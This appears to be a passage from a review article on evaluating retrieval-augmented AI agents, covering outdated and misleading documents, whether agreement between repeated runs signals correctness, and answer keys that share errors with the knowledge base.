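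The search engine was no better at finding current documents than outdated ones. A current document appeared in the top five results for 87% of questions, and an outdated one for 88%. When Ouyang and colleagues made the search favour recent documents, the figure for outdated documents fell to 50%, but the figure for current documents also fell, to 70%. Embedding models returned an outdated passage in the top five for more than half of the questions.

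They then measured how one outdated passage affects a model that also has the current one. In the table, the model always reads four passages. One contains the current answer, and the other three are either all distracting or two distracting and one outdated. In the remaining answers, the model expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
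|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 5% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 69% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

The models lost 12 to 22 points of accuracy even though their input included the right answer, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. Accuracy also depended on the order of the passages. With the same mix of passages, Llama 3.1 70B was right 88% of the time when the newest came first and 74% when it came last. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, with 41% when the newest came first and 62% when it came last.

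Llama 3.1's training cutoff is December 2023, before any of these changes, so its old answers could have come from training. The comparison still shows that the outdated passage caused extra errors, because only the passages differed between the two conditions. However, the scoring counted all incorrect answers together, so those errors weren't necessarily the old answer.

HoH's outdated documents are also less varied than real ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they are mostly earlier versions of the same article and therefore very similar. Hu and colleagues add that nearly all of the competing documents in HoH are older than the correct one, so a model could do well by always choosing the newest. Their results show larger losses when some of the wrong pages are recent.

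### RAGuard

Some real documents mislead without stating anything false. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a dataset called RAGuard, which contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 Reddit posts. In one example, a claim concerned 2010 and the post described the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Both could be true, but the model treated the post as contradicting the claim. A test that plants wrong dates and names would miss this kind of error.

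Zeng and colleagues asked eight models whether each claim was true, first without documents and then with one or five retrieved posts. The prompts warned that posts might be irrelevant or wrong. All eight models were less accurate with posts than without them. The table shows four of the models, and its last column gives results when they read only posts classed as misleading.

| Model | No posts | One post | Five posts | Misleading posts only |
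|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

The drop for o4-mini is under a point and could be chance. The low scores in the last column are less surprising given how Zeng and colleagues classed the posts. They had GPT-4 judge each claim from a single post, and called the post misleading if GPT-4 got the claim wrong. Low scores on those posts therefore show that other models make many of the same mistakes as GPT-4. Because the class is defined by GPT-4's mistakes, the 11% of posts in it is not an estimate of how much of Reddit is false.

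Other researchers have used human labels. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) uses health documents that expert assessors had marked as helpful, harmful or neutral, alongside adversarial ones. Such labels don't depend on any model's mistakes, but they take far more work to produce.

RAGuard is also a harsh test because its knowledge base consists entirely of Reddit posts. A knowledge base of company manuals would contain fewer opinions and probably more documents that answer the question. The finding that retrieval made every model worse applies to this collection and these claims, many of which the models could already judge from training.

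### Newer models

Retrieval had the opposite effect when Hu and colleagues gave 13 models live web search in 2026. Every model became more accurate on recent facts, with GPT-5.4 rising from 49% to 70%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 34% to 65% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 26% to 49%. The models couldn't have learned many of these facts in training, so they had more to gain from searching than RAGuard's models did.

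GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed often, mostly after they had found the necessary evidence. To find out why, Hu and colleagues reran the failed questions with only the correct pages. If the model then succeeded, they put the other pages back, and if it failed again, they attributed the failure to distraction. This comes close to identifying the cause of real errors, although it doesn't show which page was responsible. As with Yigit-Sert's filter, chance differences between runs could also explain some of these failures.

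Ahmed and colleagues used real errors but planted them in the model's input. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end *Chevron* deference, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies' readings of the law. The researchers added the old guidance as a single line in a fixed format.

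With a neutral heading and no instruction to trust the document, the old guidance overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct medical answers and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their knowledge raised these figures to 66% and 75%. With that instruction, the rate across four open models varied by subject, from 17% in software to 91% in medicine. GPT-5.5 gave nearly all the current answers on its own, but it lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

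As a control, Ahmed and colleagues gave six of the open models the current guidance in the same format, and none of them switched from a right medical answer to a wrong one. This rules out the format as the cause, but it doesn't show how many answers would have changed by chance, because the control document also gave the right answer.

They also tested whether models can use dates to tell when advice has expired. For 50 of the reversals, they changed only the date of the question, from before the reversal to after it, and kept the old document. Qwen2.5 72B switched from the old answer to the new one in six cases and Llama 3.1 70B in seven. Once the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, the models switched in 50 and 47 cases, respectively. A knowledge base written before the change can't contain that statement, so an agent that relies on it has little to indicate that the advice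 has expired.

### How often a deployed agent repeats errors

An inheritance rate measured with planted errors applies only to similar errors. It can't be used to estimate how often users will encounter an error, because the tester decides how many to plant.

A time-shifted question set measures how often an agent gives outdated answers about facts that have changed. How often users get outdated answers also depends on the share of their questions that concern such facts. If an agent gives the old answer to 80% of questions about changed facts, and 5% of users' questions are about them, 4% of all its answers will be out of date. The test can't detect misprints or misreadings that were in the knowledge base from the start.

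The published figures come from questions that researchers selected, so they don't give this rate either. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) reports that ordinary retrieval gave an outdated value 15–40% of the time when the system had to answer. However, the questions were about changing facts, and Yadav's company sells an alternative. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is clear. This suggests that agents often encounter errors, but it doesn't show how often they repeat them.

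The direct method is to audit a random sample of real questions. Suppose reviewers check 400 answers and find 12 that are wrong and match a false statement in the knowledge base, a rate of 3% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 5%. To see how many of these errors the documents caused, they can rerun the agent several times on each question, with and without the false statements corrected. The audit covers all kinds of error in the proportions users meet them, but it is slow. Reviewers also need a source other than the knowledge base, because if they checked the answers against it, they would mark all 12 as correct.

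## Does agreement still indicate correctness when every run reads the same documents?

People who treat steadiness as evidence of reliability rely on results like Mehta's on HotpotQA, where agents were right much more often on questions they handled consistently. Critics reply that agreement is a much weaker sign of correctness when every run reads the same documents. Julka provides the most direct evidence on this point.

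### More runs, same evidence

Two things can vary between runs. The search returns a set of passages, which Julka calls the context, and the model then writes an answer from it. The probability of an answer to a given question is therefore an average over all the contexts the search might return:

P(answer) = sum over all contexts of P(context) × P(answer, given that context)

Repeated runs sample little besides the model's wording when the search nearly always returns the same context, but they also sample the evidence when it returns many different contexts.

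Suppose a search returns passages about the wrong person in 95% of runs and about the right person in 5%, and the model always names the person in its passages. Five runs will all be wrong 77% of the time and twenty runs 36% of the time, so a tester who keeps repeating the run will probably see a disagreement. If the search returns the wrong passages every time, repeating the run will not reveal the error. Julka also derives a limit for the cases in between. When one context comes up 95% of the time, the probability of any answer is within five percentage points of what it would be if that context always came up.

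Repeated searches in real systems can return nearly the same documents every time. Wang, Tallent and colleagues got identical documents each time they repeated a query. Julka's main system can vary its searches more, because it can break a question into parts and search for each. Even so, on 221 HotpotQA questions, its five searches per question started from almost the same names (an average overlap of 0.99, where 1 means identical). The passages they retrieved overlapped less, at 0.65.

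This system gave the wrong answer about the temple in front of the Osireion, naming Ramesses II instead of Seti I. It stores its documents as a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things with labelled links between them. It found the temple in the graph and followed a link to Ramesses II, who completed the temple and built another nearby. All five runs received the same evidence. A second system, which had no graph and searched by the similarity of embeddings (dense retrieval), made the same mistake.

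The five answers matched, so comparing them with each other revealed no problem, but comparing them with the passages did. Julka used a small language model to check whether each passage supported or contradicted the answer, and it classed every one as a contradiction. The knowledge base therefore held text that could have exposed the error. If the documents had named Ramesses II, the passages would have supported the answer, and this check would have missed the error too. Something similar happened on a question about which country skipped the 1991 Baltic Cup, a football tournament. The system answered "Estonia" in every run and the passages appeared to support this, but the answer key listed "Belarus".

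### How often errors show no disagreement

Julka ran both systems on six question sets, using GPT-4o-mini to answer each question five times at temperature 1. PubMedQA has yes/no/maybe questions about medical research, and RealMedQA has clinical questions. The other four sets use Wikipedia and require the system to combine facts. One of these, HotpotQA FullWiki, uses a single collection of documents for all its questions, whereas the ordinary HotpotQA set gives each question its own.

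A wrong answer counted as a consistent error if all five answers had the same meaning and a numerical measure of their spread was at its minimum. The table gives the share of wrong answers that were consistent errors, with the number of wrong answers in brackets.

| Question set | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, graph | Consistent errors, dense | Consistent errors, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 75.0% | 73.0% | 84% (25) | 67% (27) |
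| RealMedQA | 95.0% | 94.6% | 9% (11) | 8% (12) |
| HotpotQA | 65.5% | 60.5% | 59% (78) | 46% (94) |
| HotpotQA FullWiki | 72.1% | 66.5% | 45% (58) | 18% (73) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 71.2% | 68.9% | 79% (61) | 55% (76) |
| MuSiQue | 47.8% | 39.4% | 51% (47) | 42% (57) |
| All | | | 59% (280) | 42% (339) |

Checking only for disagreement would have missed 59% of the errors with dense retrieval and 42% of those with the graph. More runs might not have helped much, since 68% of the errors were still consistent when Julka took 20 answers per question from the dense system on part of 2WikiMultiHopQA.

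The difference between the systems fits the explanation that shared passages cause the agreement. On HotpotQA FullWiki, the passages from different runs overlapped by 0.83 with dense retrieval and 0.52 with the graph, and the dense system had far more consistent errors. In the separate test of 221 questions, the graph system's wrong answers varied less when passages overlapped more between runs, but the correlation was weak (−0.24). The two systems also organise their prompts differently, so overlap may not explain the whole gap.

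Julka treats the 42% and 59% as upper limits on how often a bad search makes runs agree on a wrong answer, because runs can agree for other reasons. The model may have learned the wrong answer in training and ignored good passages. The answer key may be wrong or the question ambiguous, as with one about an institution whose founding year is disputed. Runs can also agree by chance, since an agent that gives a particular wrong answer 70% of the time will give it five times in a row on 17% of attempts.

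The limit applies only to Julka's strict definition of agreement. If answers with the same meaning count as agreeing regardless of wording, the figures rise to 67% for dense retrieval and 52% for the graph. The figures also don't cover bad searches that produce several different wrong answers. Julka didn't run the model closed-book on the same questions, so we can't tell how many of the consistent errors would have occurred without documents.

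### Consistent errors without a knowledge base

Some consistent errors almost certainly would have occurred even without shared documents. Julka tested a restricted version of the graph system that could not fall back on dense retrieval when the graph search failed. It made 48 consistent errors on the clinical questions, and the search had returned nothing usable for any of them. In each case, the model gave the same wrong answer five times from its training alone.

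This also limits what we can learn from Julka's only direct experiment on overlap. In the restricted system, Julka randomly varied the passages chosen, which cut the overlap between runs from 0.67 to 0.29, but the number of consistent errors stayed at 24. All 24 came from questions with no usable passages, so there was nothing to vary. Nobody seems to have tried this on questions where the search returns the wrong passages.

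Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked closed-book Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, questions about trivia and science. They counted an error as consistent only if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer at temperature zero. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones or slightly more. Checking for agreement between runs would therefore miss a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

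Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that flags answers when samples differ in meaning. When it had to tell a right answer from an inconsistent error, it identified the error 82–92% of the time. When the error was consistent, its accuracy was only 36–54%, about as good as guessing or worse. The drop follows almost by definition, because right answers sometimes vary while consistent errors don't.

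Different models often make different consistent errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error on a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Asking a second model is therefore a good way to catch errors that come from training. It is probably less useful when both models read the same false document. In RAGStress, all five models did worse with false documents than with none.

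Coding agents are a related case, because every run on a task starts from the same bug report. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models attempt 50 SWE-bench tasks, ten from each of five Python projects, five times each. GPT-5 submitted a repair in all 250 runs, but only 44% of its repairs passed the projects' tests. The table counts the tasks on which a model submitted a repair in all five runs and every repair failed.

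| Model | Runs that passed | Tasks with five failed repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 of 50 |

In one task, the astronomy library astropy silently converted a user's data to another type, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it. GPT-5 misread the task the same way and also failed all five runs. Asking models to state their understanding of the bug before editing changed overall pass rates little. GPT-5's went from 44.4% to 46.0%, and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%.

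Five failed repairs don't always come from the same misreading, however. On the tasks where GPT-5 failed every time, its repairs overlapped by 0.36 on a measure of shared code, compared with 0.05 for repairs to unrelated bugs. Mehta takes this as evidence that the model kept arriving at the same wrong repair. But two attempts at one bug would overlap somewhat anyway, because they usually edit the same part of the program. A better baseline would be the overlap between attempts at the same bug that are based on different readings of it.

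Different models also tended to fail on the same tasks. GPT-5 failed on 19 tasks and Llama 4 on 33. The overlap Mehta reports implies that about 17 tasks were in both groups, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance. Misleading bug reports could cause this overlap, but so could hard tasks.

### Does retrieval make answers steadier?

If closed-book models already make consistent errors, the question here is whether a knowledge base adds more. The Con-RAG test that gave every paraphrase of a question the same documents is still the clearest evidence that a knowledge base can make answers steadier without making them more accurate.

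In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) asked four small models to judge whether another model's answers to factual questions were right, first from memory and then with three web search results. They measured uncertainty within a single verdict using entropy, which is highest when the judge gives "true" and "false" equal probability and zero when it is certain of one. Searching lowered uncertainty or left it unchanged on 71–86% of items and raised it on the rest. A judge with lower entropy would give the same verdict more often if asked repeatedly with the same search results, although they didn't test this.

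In Badshah and colleagues' experiment, the judges' greater certainty was often justified. The researchers used labelled examples to set a certainty threshold for each judge, so that no more than a chosen share of accepted verdicts would be wrong. With a limit of 20%, they could accept 7% of one judge's verdicts on a set of Google search questions when it relied on memory alone, and 82% when it could also search. Errors stayed within the limit on questions not used to set the threshold. Good evidence can therefore make a model both more certain and more accurate, but the researchers needed labelled answers to find out how much certainty was enough.

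False evidence can make a model sound more certain too. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of wrong answers from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). For both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher on average after three false passages than after clean ones. One false passage among three raised the average by 1.2 points for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Llama.

Those are large increases on a two-point scale, but Yigit-Sert had told the model that wrote the false passages to sound confident and academic, so GPT-4o and Llama may just have copied the style. The ratings also describe how a single answer sounds. An agent could give five assertive answers that all differ, so this is weaker evidence about agreement than the Con-RAG result.

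### Checking the documents as well as the answers

Julka proposes accepting an answer only if it passes three tests. The five answers must vary less than is typical for that question set. The retrieved passages must not, on balance, contradict the answer. And the graph must contain a path of about the expected length from the things named in the question to the answer.

The graph system produced 1,117 answers, of which 69.7% were right. Only 86 (7.7%) passed all three tests, and 79 of those were right, a precision of 91.9%. The other answers aren't necessarily wrong, but a user would need another way to check them.

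The 91.9% somewhat overstates how well the method works. More than half of the accepted answers (48) came from RealMedQA, where the system was right 94.6% of the time anyway. Julka also tuned the graph test on that set. On the other five sets, 31 of 38 accepted answers (82%) were right, compared with 63% of all answers. That still looks like a real improvement, but with so few answers, the true accuracy of accepted answers on those five sets could be anywhere from about 67% to 91%.

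Low variation was useful by itself. When Julka accepted the same number of answers based only on how much the five answers varied, 81.4% were right. The steadiest answers were about 12 percentage points more accurate than average, even though runs in this system often share documents. Checking the passages and the graph added another 10 points.

The two extra tests rejected most right answers. At least one of them flagged 134 of the 141 consistent errors, but only 86 of the roughly 560 answers in the steadier half passed both, so a flag is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The seven consistent errors that neither test flagged are probably the seven wrong answers that the method accepted, because an answer that never varies also passes the first test.

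### What agreement is worth

Mehta's and Julka's findings are compatible, because disagreement between runs can be good evidence of an error even when agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. In the invented example below, an agent's usual answer is right on 700 of 1,000 questions. Adding a knowledge base makes its runs agree more often, but its usual answer is still right on only 700.

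| | Without the knowledge base | With the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on which all runs agree | 630 of 700 | 686 of 700 |
| Wrong answers on which all runs agree | 150 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Accuracy when all runs agree | 81% | 72% |
| Error rate when runs disagree | 68% | 68% |

When runs disagree, the answer is wrong 68% of the time, as before. But they now disagree on only 44 questions instead of 220, and 270 of the 300 errors occur on questions where they agree. Agreement used to raise the chance that an answer was right from 70% to 81%, and now raises it only to 72%.

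In Mehta's HotpotQA study, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Claude was more accurate, but repeating the question was less likely to expose its mistakes.

To measure how well agreement indicates correctness for a particular agent, a tester can run it several times on questions with an independent answer key and check its accuracy on those where every run agrees. If 90 of 100 such answers are right, the agent's accuracy when its runs agree is probably between 83% and 94%. The tester should compare this with the agent's overall accuracy and report what share of its errors were unanimous. The tester should update both figures when the knowledge base changes.

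An average score can hide the difference between questions an agent always gets wrong and those it sometimes gets right. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use scientific simulation software, recommends publishing a histogram of per-question scores to show this difference. In one of its examples, 59% of questions switched between right and wrong on reruns, while the standard deviation of overall accuracy was only 5.5 points.

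The tester should also calculate accuracy separately for questions where the retrieved documents are right, wrong or missing. An agent might be right on 98% of its unanimous answers when the documents are right and on 20% when they are wrong. If 10% of its unanimous answers were based on wrong documents, its overall accuracy on them would be about 90%. If that share rose to 30% because the knowledge base was neglected, accuracy would fall to about 75%, even though the runs would still all agree.

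When there is no answer key, Julka suggests hiding the evidence the search relied on most and asking again. If the answer changes, it depended on that evidence. If it stays the same, the agent either found support elsewhere or already had the answer from training, and either way the answer could still be wrong. Julka hasn't tested this method, and it isn't clear how much evidence a tester would need to hide.

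## Is the answer key independent of the knowledge base?

A tester who compares answers with a key can only find mistakes that the key doesn't contain. If the key and the knowledge base come from the same source, an error in that source can appear in both. When the agent repeats the error, the grader marks the answer correct because it matches the key. Running the agent again produces the same answer and the same grade.

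### A reversed ranking

Suppose a knowledge base is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, and an agent always gives the answer it finds there. The key has the same wrong answer for 80 of those 100 questions and is right on the other 920. A second agent answers closed-book and is right on 92% of questions, with errors unrelated to the key's.

| Questions | Number | Knowledge-grounded agent marked right | Closed-book agent marked right |
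|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base and key both right | 900 | 900 | 828 |
| Knowledge base and key share an error | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Only the knowledge base wrong | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Total marked right | 1,000 | 980 | 846 |
| Truly right | 1,000 | 900 | 920 |

The knowledge-grounded agent scores 98%, but its true accuracy is 90%. The closed-book agent scores about 85%, but its true accuracy is 92%, because about 74 of its correct answers don't match the key. A tester would conclude that the knowledge base had raised accuracy by 13 points, when it had lowered it by two.

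Errors shared by the answer key and the knowledge base also distort the measured split between bias and variance. The knowledge-grounded agent makes consistent errors on 100 questions, but the tester sees only 20 of them. The key doesn't affect variance, so the agent appears very steady with little bias, just as it would if it had really improved.

The example assumes that the agent always follows its documents and that the key has no errors of its own. It also assumes that the closed-book agent is equally accurate on all three groups of questions and never gives the key's wrong answer. That last assumption is doubtful if the model learned the same mistakes in training. If it gave the key's wrong answer on 40 of the 80 questions but was still right on 920 overall, it would score 92%, which happens to be its true accuracy, and would still rank below the other agent.

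More generally, let e be the share of questions the knowledge base gets wrong, and s the share of those errors that also appear in the answer key. The knowledge-grounded agent scores 1 − e(1 − s), and a closed-book agent with true accuracy a scores a(1 − es). With the figures above, the ranking reverses once the key contains 11 of the knowledge base's 100 errors.

### Keys written from the knowledge base

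The answer key is least independent of the knowledge base when someone writes the questions and answers from that knowledge base. In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) did this with a knowledge graph of 8,146 concepts, almost all of it written by language models under O'Hare's direction. A program generated 510 questions from the graph's links. One asked for the immediate parent concept of "Affective Computing", and the key's answer was "Human Computer Interaction" because the graph places it there.

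Ten models answered the questions unaided and then with an extract from the graph added to their input. O'Hare measured recall, the share of the names in the answer key that appeared in an answer. Recall averaged 0.265 without the extract and about 0.92 with it.

O'Hare then calculated what a program would score by returning the extract word for word. This copy baseline was 0.964, and all ten models scored 0.022 to 0.067 below it. The table counts every name in the key once for each model.

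| | Name in the answer | Name not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the extract | 9,865 | 735 |
| Name not in the extract | 3 | 757 |

The models found only three of 11,360 names that the extract hadn't already given them. They may still have done more than copy. If an extract states that Project A uses Module B and that Module B requires Component C, a model has to combine the two facts to work out which component Project A needs. But "Component C" is already in the extract, so a model that simply copied the name would score just as well. O'Hare concludes that the recall score can't establish whether a model reasoned.

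Matching the answer key doesn't establish that the graph is right. Automated checks reject logical contradictions in the graph but don't test its facts, and O'Hare documents no systematic human review. If the graph had put Affective Computing under the wrong parent, a model that repeated the error would have matched the key.

The worked example assumes an agent that always follows its documents, and the same data suggest that models come close to this. In the 760 cases where the extract lacked the name, the models gave the name 92 times without the extract and three times with it. Some of the 92 answers only mentioned the name in passing, but a GPT-4.1 judge accepted 71 of them as real answers and none of the three.

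Questions written from a knowledge base also tend to use its vocabulary, which makes the right passage easier to find. O'Hare had a model reword 506 of the questions to avoid the graph's terms. The copy baseline's score fell from 0.964 to 0.328 because the keyword search now often returned the wrong part of the graph.

A separate test measured the quality of whole answers. Qwen3.8-27B answered 114 questions with and without the graph, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 5 against a reference. The graph raised the average score by 0.27 points (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.45). When Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers instead, the gain was 0.34 points.

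This is better evidence that the graph is useful, but it isn't fully independent either. The references for 54 of the questions came from the graph, and those questions accounted for about nine-tenths of the 0.27-point gain. The gain was 0.05 points on the other 60, whose references came from elsewhere, but both versions scored nearly full marks on those, so there was little room for improvement.

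The extract's facts may not have produced any of the gain. In a follow-up on 57 questions about the graph's subjects, the right extract raised scores by 0.81 points over no extract, and an extract retrieved for a different question raised them by 0.63. The difference between the two could be due to chance.

Kassis (2026) openly acknowledges the same problem in a test of MIMEO, an open-source tool that compiles a named expert's public work into a file for an agent to load. The test used files on four AI researchers and engineers, and 20 questions that each drew on a single talk, essay or other record. The agent with the file scored 20 out of 20 with all four grading models. Kassis writes that this "follows from the design", because each question and its answer came from an item in the material used to write the file.

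Other comparisons in the study are more informative. The closed-book versions of the agent answered at most 10 of the 20 questions, so the model didn't already know much of this material. A simple keyword search over the same records answered 15 to 17. The search had access to the same answers as MIMEO, but nobody had selected them for it in advance. MIMEO's lead of three to five questions is too small to show that the compiled file is better than searching.

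A key written from one record can also cause true answers to be marked wrong. One question asked what the researcher Kaiming He calls the most important discovery of deep learning. The key's answer was that learned representations transfer to other tasks. Two versions of the agent, told to answer as He but given no sources, chose residual connections. Kassis notes that this mismatch with the record doesn't prove He never held that view.

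### One source behind both

An answer key and a knowledge base can share a source even if the key's writers never saw the knowledge base. The most common shared source is Wikipedia, which supplies both the documents and the answers for many tests of knowledge-grounded agents.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, measured how often the English Wikipedia contradicts itself. They used an agent to search the encyclopedia for statements that conflicted with any of 700 randomly chosen facts. The agent flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23. They estimate that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts conflict with another, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%.

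These conflicts also affect test sets. In AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have unique answers, 4.0% of the answers contradict something else in the same copy of Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking set, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported have the same problem.

One conflict concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table dates the title to 1492, the year of his birth. An agent that retrieved the table would give the wrong year, and a grader would mark it correct if the answer key's writer had used the same table.

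The 3.3% measures conflicts within Wikipedia, so it doesn't estimate how often a Wikipedia-based key is wrong. When two pages conflict, the key may have the correct version. A search within Wikipedia also can't find an error that every page repeats, because the error causes no conflict.

In Mehta's evidence on agreement between runs, the agents searched the same Wikipedia paragraphs that HotpotQA's answers come from, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with Wikipedia. They are probably close to true accuracy, since most of Wikipedia is right. But we can't tell from them how often runs agree on an answer that Wikipedia gets wrong, because such answers count as correct.

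### Documents that contain the test answers

RAGStress goes further, because the topic of each clean document that Yang and colleagues built is an MMLU question that the agent later has to answer. The document lists all four options and marks the correct one with an asterisk.

With these documents, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 42.3% to 98.6%. Yang and colleagues treat this condition as an upper limit and acknowledge that they gave up realism to get answers a program can check. The condition is a good control because it confirms that the search finds the right document and that the model can use it. It doesn't show how much a small model would gain from a clean set of manuals or articles, where the model has to find the answer in text that wasn't written around the question.

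The errors that Yang and colleagues planted contradict the key, so their scoring could detect them, but MMLU's own errors are in both the key and the clean documents. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions are flawed, often because the wording is unclear or more than one option is correct. The key gives the wrong option for 1.42%, and no option is right for another 0.62%.

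If the 700 questions in RAGStress are typical of MMLU, the key is wrong on about 14 of them, and a model that answered every question correctly would score about 98%. Qwen3-32B scored 100% with clean documents, so it must have chosen the key's answer on every question, including any where the key is wrong. Without those documents it scored 83.1%, and some of the answers marked wrong may have been right.

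Faulty answer keys can change rankings even without a knowledge base. Gema and colleagues found flaws in 57 of the 100 virology questions they checked, including 33 with the wrong answer in the key. One Llama 3.1 model ranked 16th on all the virology questions but tied for first on the ones without flaws.

In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on flawed questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the test during training. If so, even an agent working without the knowledge base would repeat some of the key's errors.

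### Incorporation bias in medicine

Medical researchers measure a new test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available judgement of whether a patient has the condition. If the test's own results help form that judgement, the comparison has incorporation bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this bias makes a test look better both at detecting the condition and at ruling it out.

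*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* illustrates this with a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict which finger fractures will need surgery. The study's reference standard is whether the patient had surgery, but surgeons look at the X-ray when deciding whether to operate. The article also criticises three studies of how well US police officers recognise drug impairment. In all three, a field sobriety test was both the test under study and part of the standard for judging it.

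The bias can also affect comparisons between two tests. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker for infection in newborns. In ten of them, the reference standard included the test that procalcitonin was compared with, such as C-reactive protein. That can favour the older test, much as an answer key written from the knowledge base favours the agent that reads that knowledge base.

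The analogy with medicine isn't exact, because an agent's answer usually doesn't enter the key the way a medical test's result enters the reference standard. The agent and the key agree because they rely on the same text. The remedy is still similar, since someone has to establish the truth without using the thing being tested.

### Obtaining a more independent key

The first step is to trace each answer in the key, and the knowledge base passage that answers the same question, to their original sources. Two websites that copied the same press release count as one source. Tracing can be slow or impossible if nobody kept records, which is why Gema and colleagues found many of MMLU's errors hard to trace. Original sources can also disagree. One database supported MMLU's answer about how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013, but a survey by Transparency International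 contradicted it.

A tester can also check a random sample of the key against primary records, such as laws, official registers or original measurements. The sample must include questions where the agent and the key agree. In the worked example, someone who checked only the 20 questions where the knowledge-grounded agent disagreed with the key would find the key right every time and miss all 80 shared errors. Medical researchers call a related problem partial verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that patients who test positive are often more likely to receive the reference standard, and that leaving out patients who don't receive it distorts the accuracy figures.

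Suppose reviewers check 200 random questions from the worked example and find the key wrong on 16, or 8% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 13%). Regraded on those questions with the corrected answers, the knowledge-grounded agent would score about 90% (85% to 93%) and the closed-book agent about 92% (87% to 95%). These results would show that the original 98% was too high, but not which agent is better. Reliably detecting a two-point difference would take more than 3,000 checked questions.

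Reviewing even 200 questions at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, and reviewers make mistakes too. Gema and colleagues measured how well three experts agreed on whether questions in five subjects were flawed, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1 in formal logic.

A tester could also write the whole key from different evidence. For example, they could check an agent that uses a manufacturer's data sheets against laboratory measurements of the same products. Facts that changed after the knowledge base's date are also useful, because the new answers come from later announcements. Such keys take expertise to write, and a mismatch between two sources isn't always an error. Of 331 Wikipedia contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected, more than a quarter had causes such as differing definitions, different dates or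 places, or confusion between similar names.

The copy baseline takes much less computation, since a program can calculate it without running a model. For each question, the program checks whether the key's answer appears in the exact text the agent received, then applies the same matching rule to the agent's answer. O'Hare recommends publishing all four counts, because an agent that drops 200 names and adds 200 others would have the same recall as the copy. Simple matching worked fairly well in O'Hare's study. GPT-4.1 reviewed 240 answers that the program had credited and marked 233 as stating the right relationship as well as the right name.

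The copy baseline measures how much of a score could come from the documents, but not whether the documents are true. In the worked example, it would be 98%, the same as the agent's score. A good search over an accurate knowledge base could also reach 98% against a fully independent key.

If a better key is too expensive, a tester can at least calculate how far shared errors might have distorted the result. Write A for measured accuracy, k for the share of questions on which the key is wrong, and m for the share on which the agent gives the key's wrong answer. If every question has one right answer, then:

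A − m ≤ true accuracy ≤ A + k − 2m

The lower limit removes the wrong answers that the key marked right. The upper limit also adds the remaining questions where the key is wrong, assuming the agent answered them correctly. The table applies this to the worked example, where k is 8%.

| | Measured accuracy | Repeats all the key's errors | Repeats half of them | Repeats none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
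| Knowledge-grounded agent | 98% | 90% | not possible | not possible |
| Closed-book agent | 85% | 77% | 81–85% | 85–93% |

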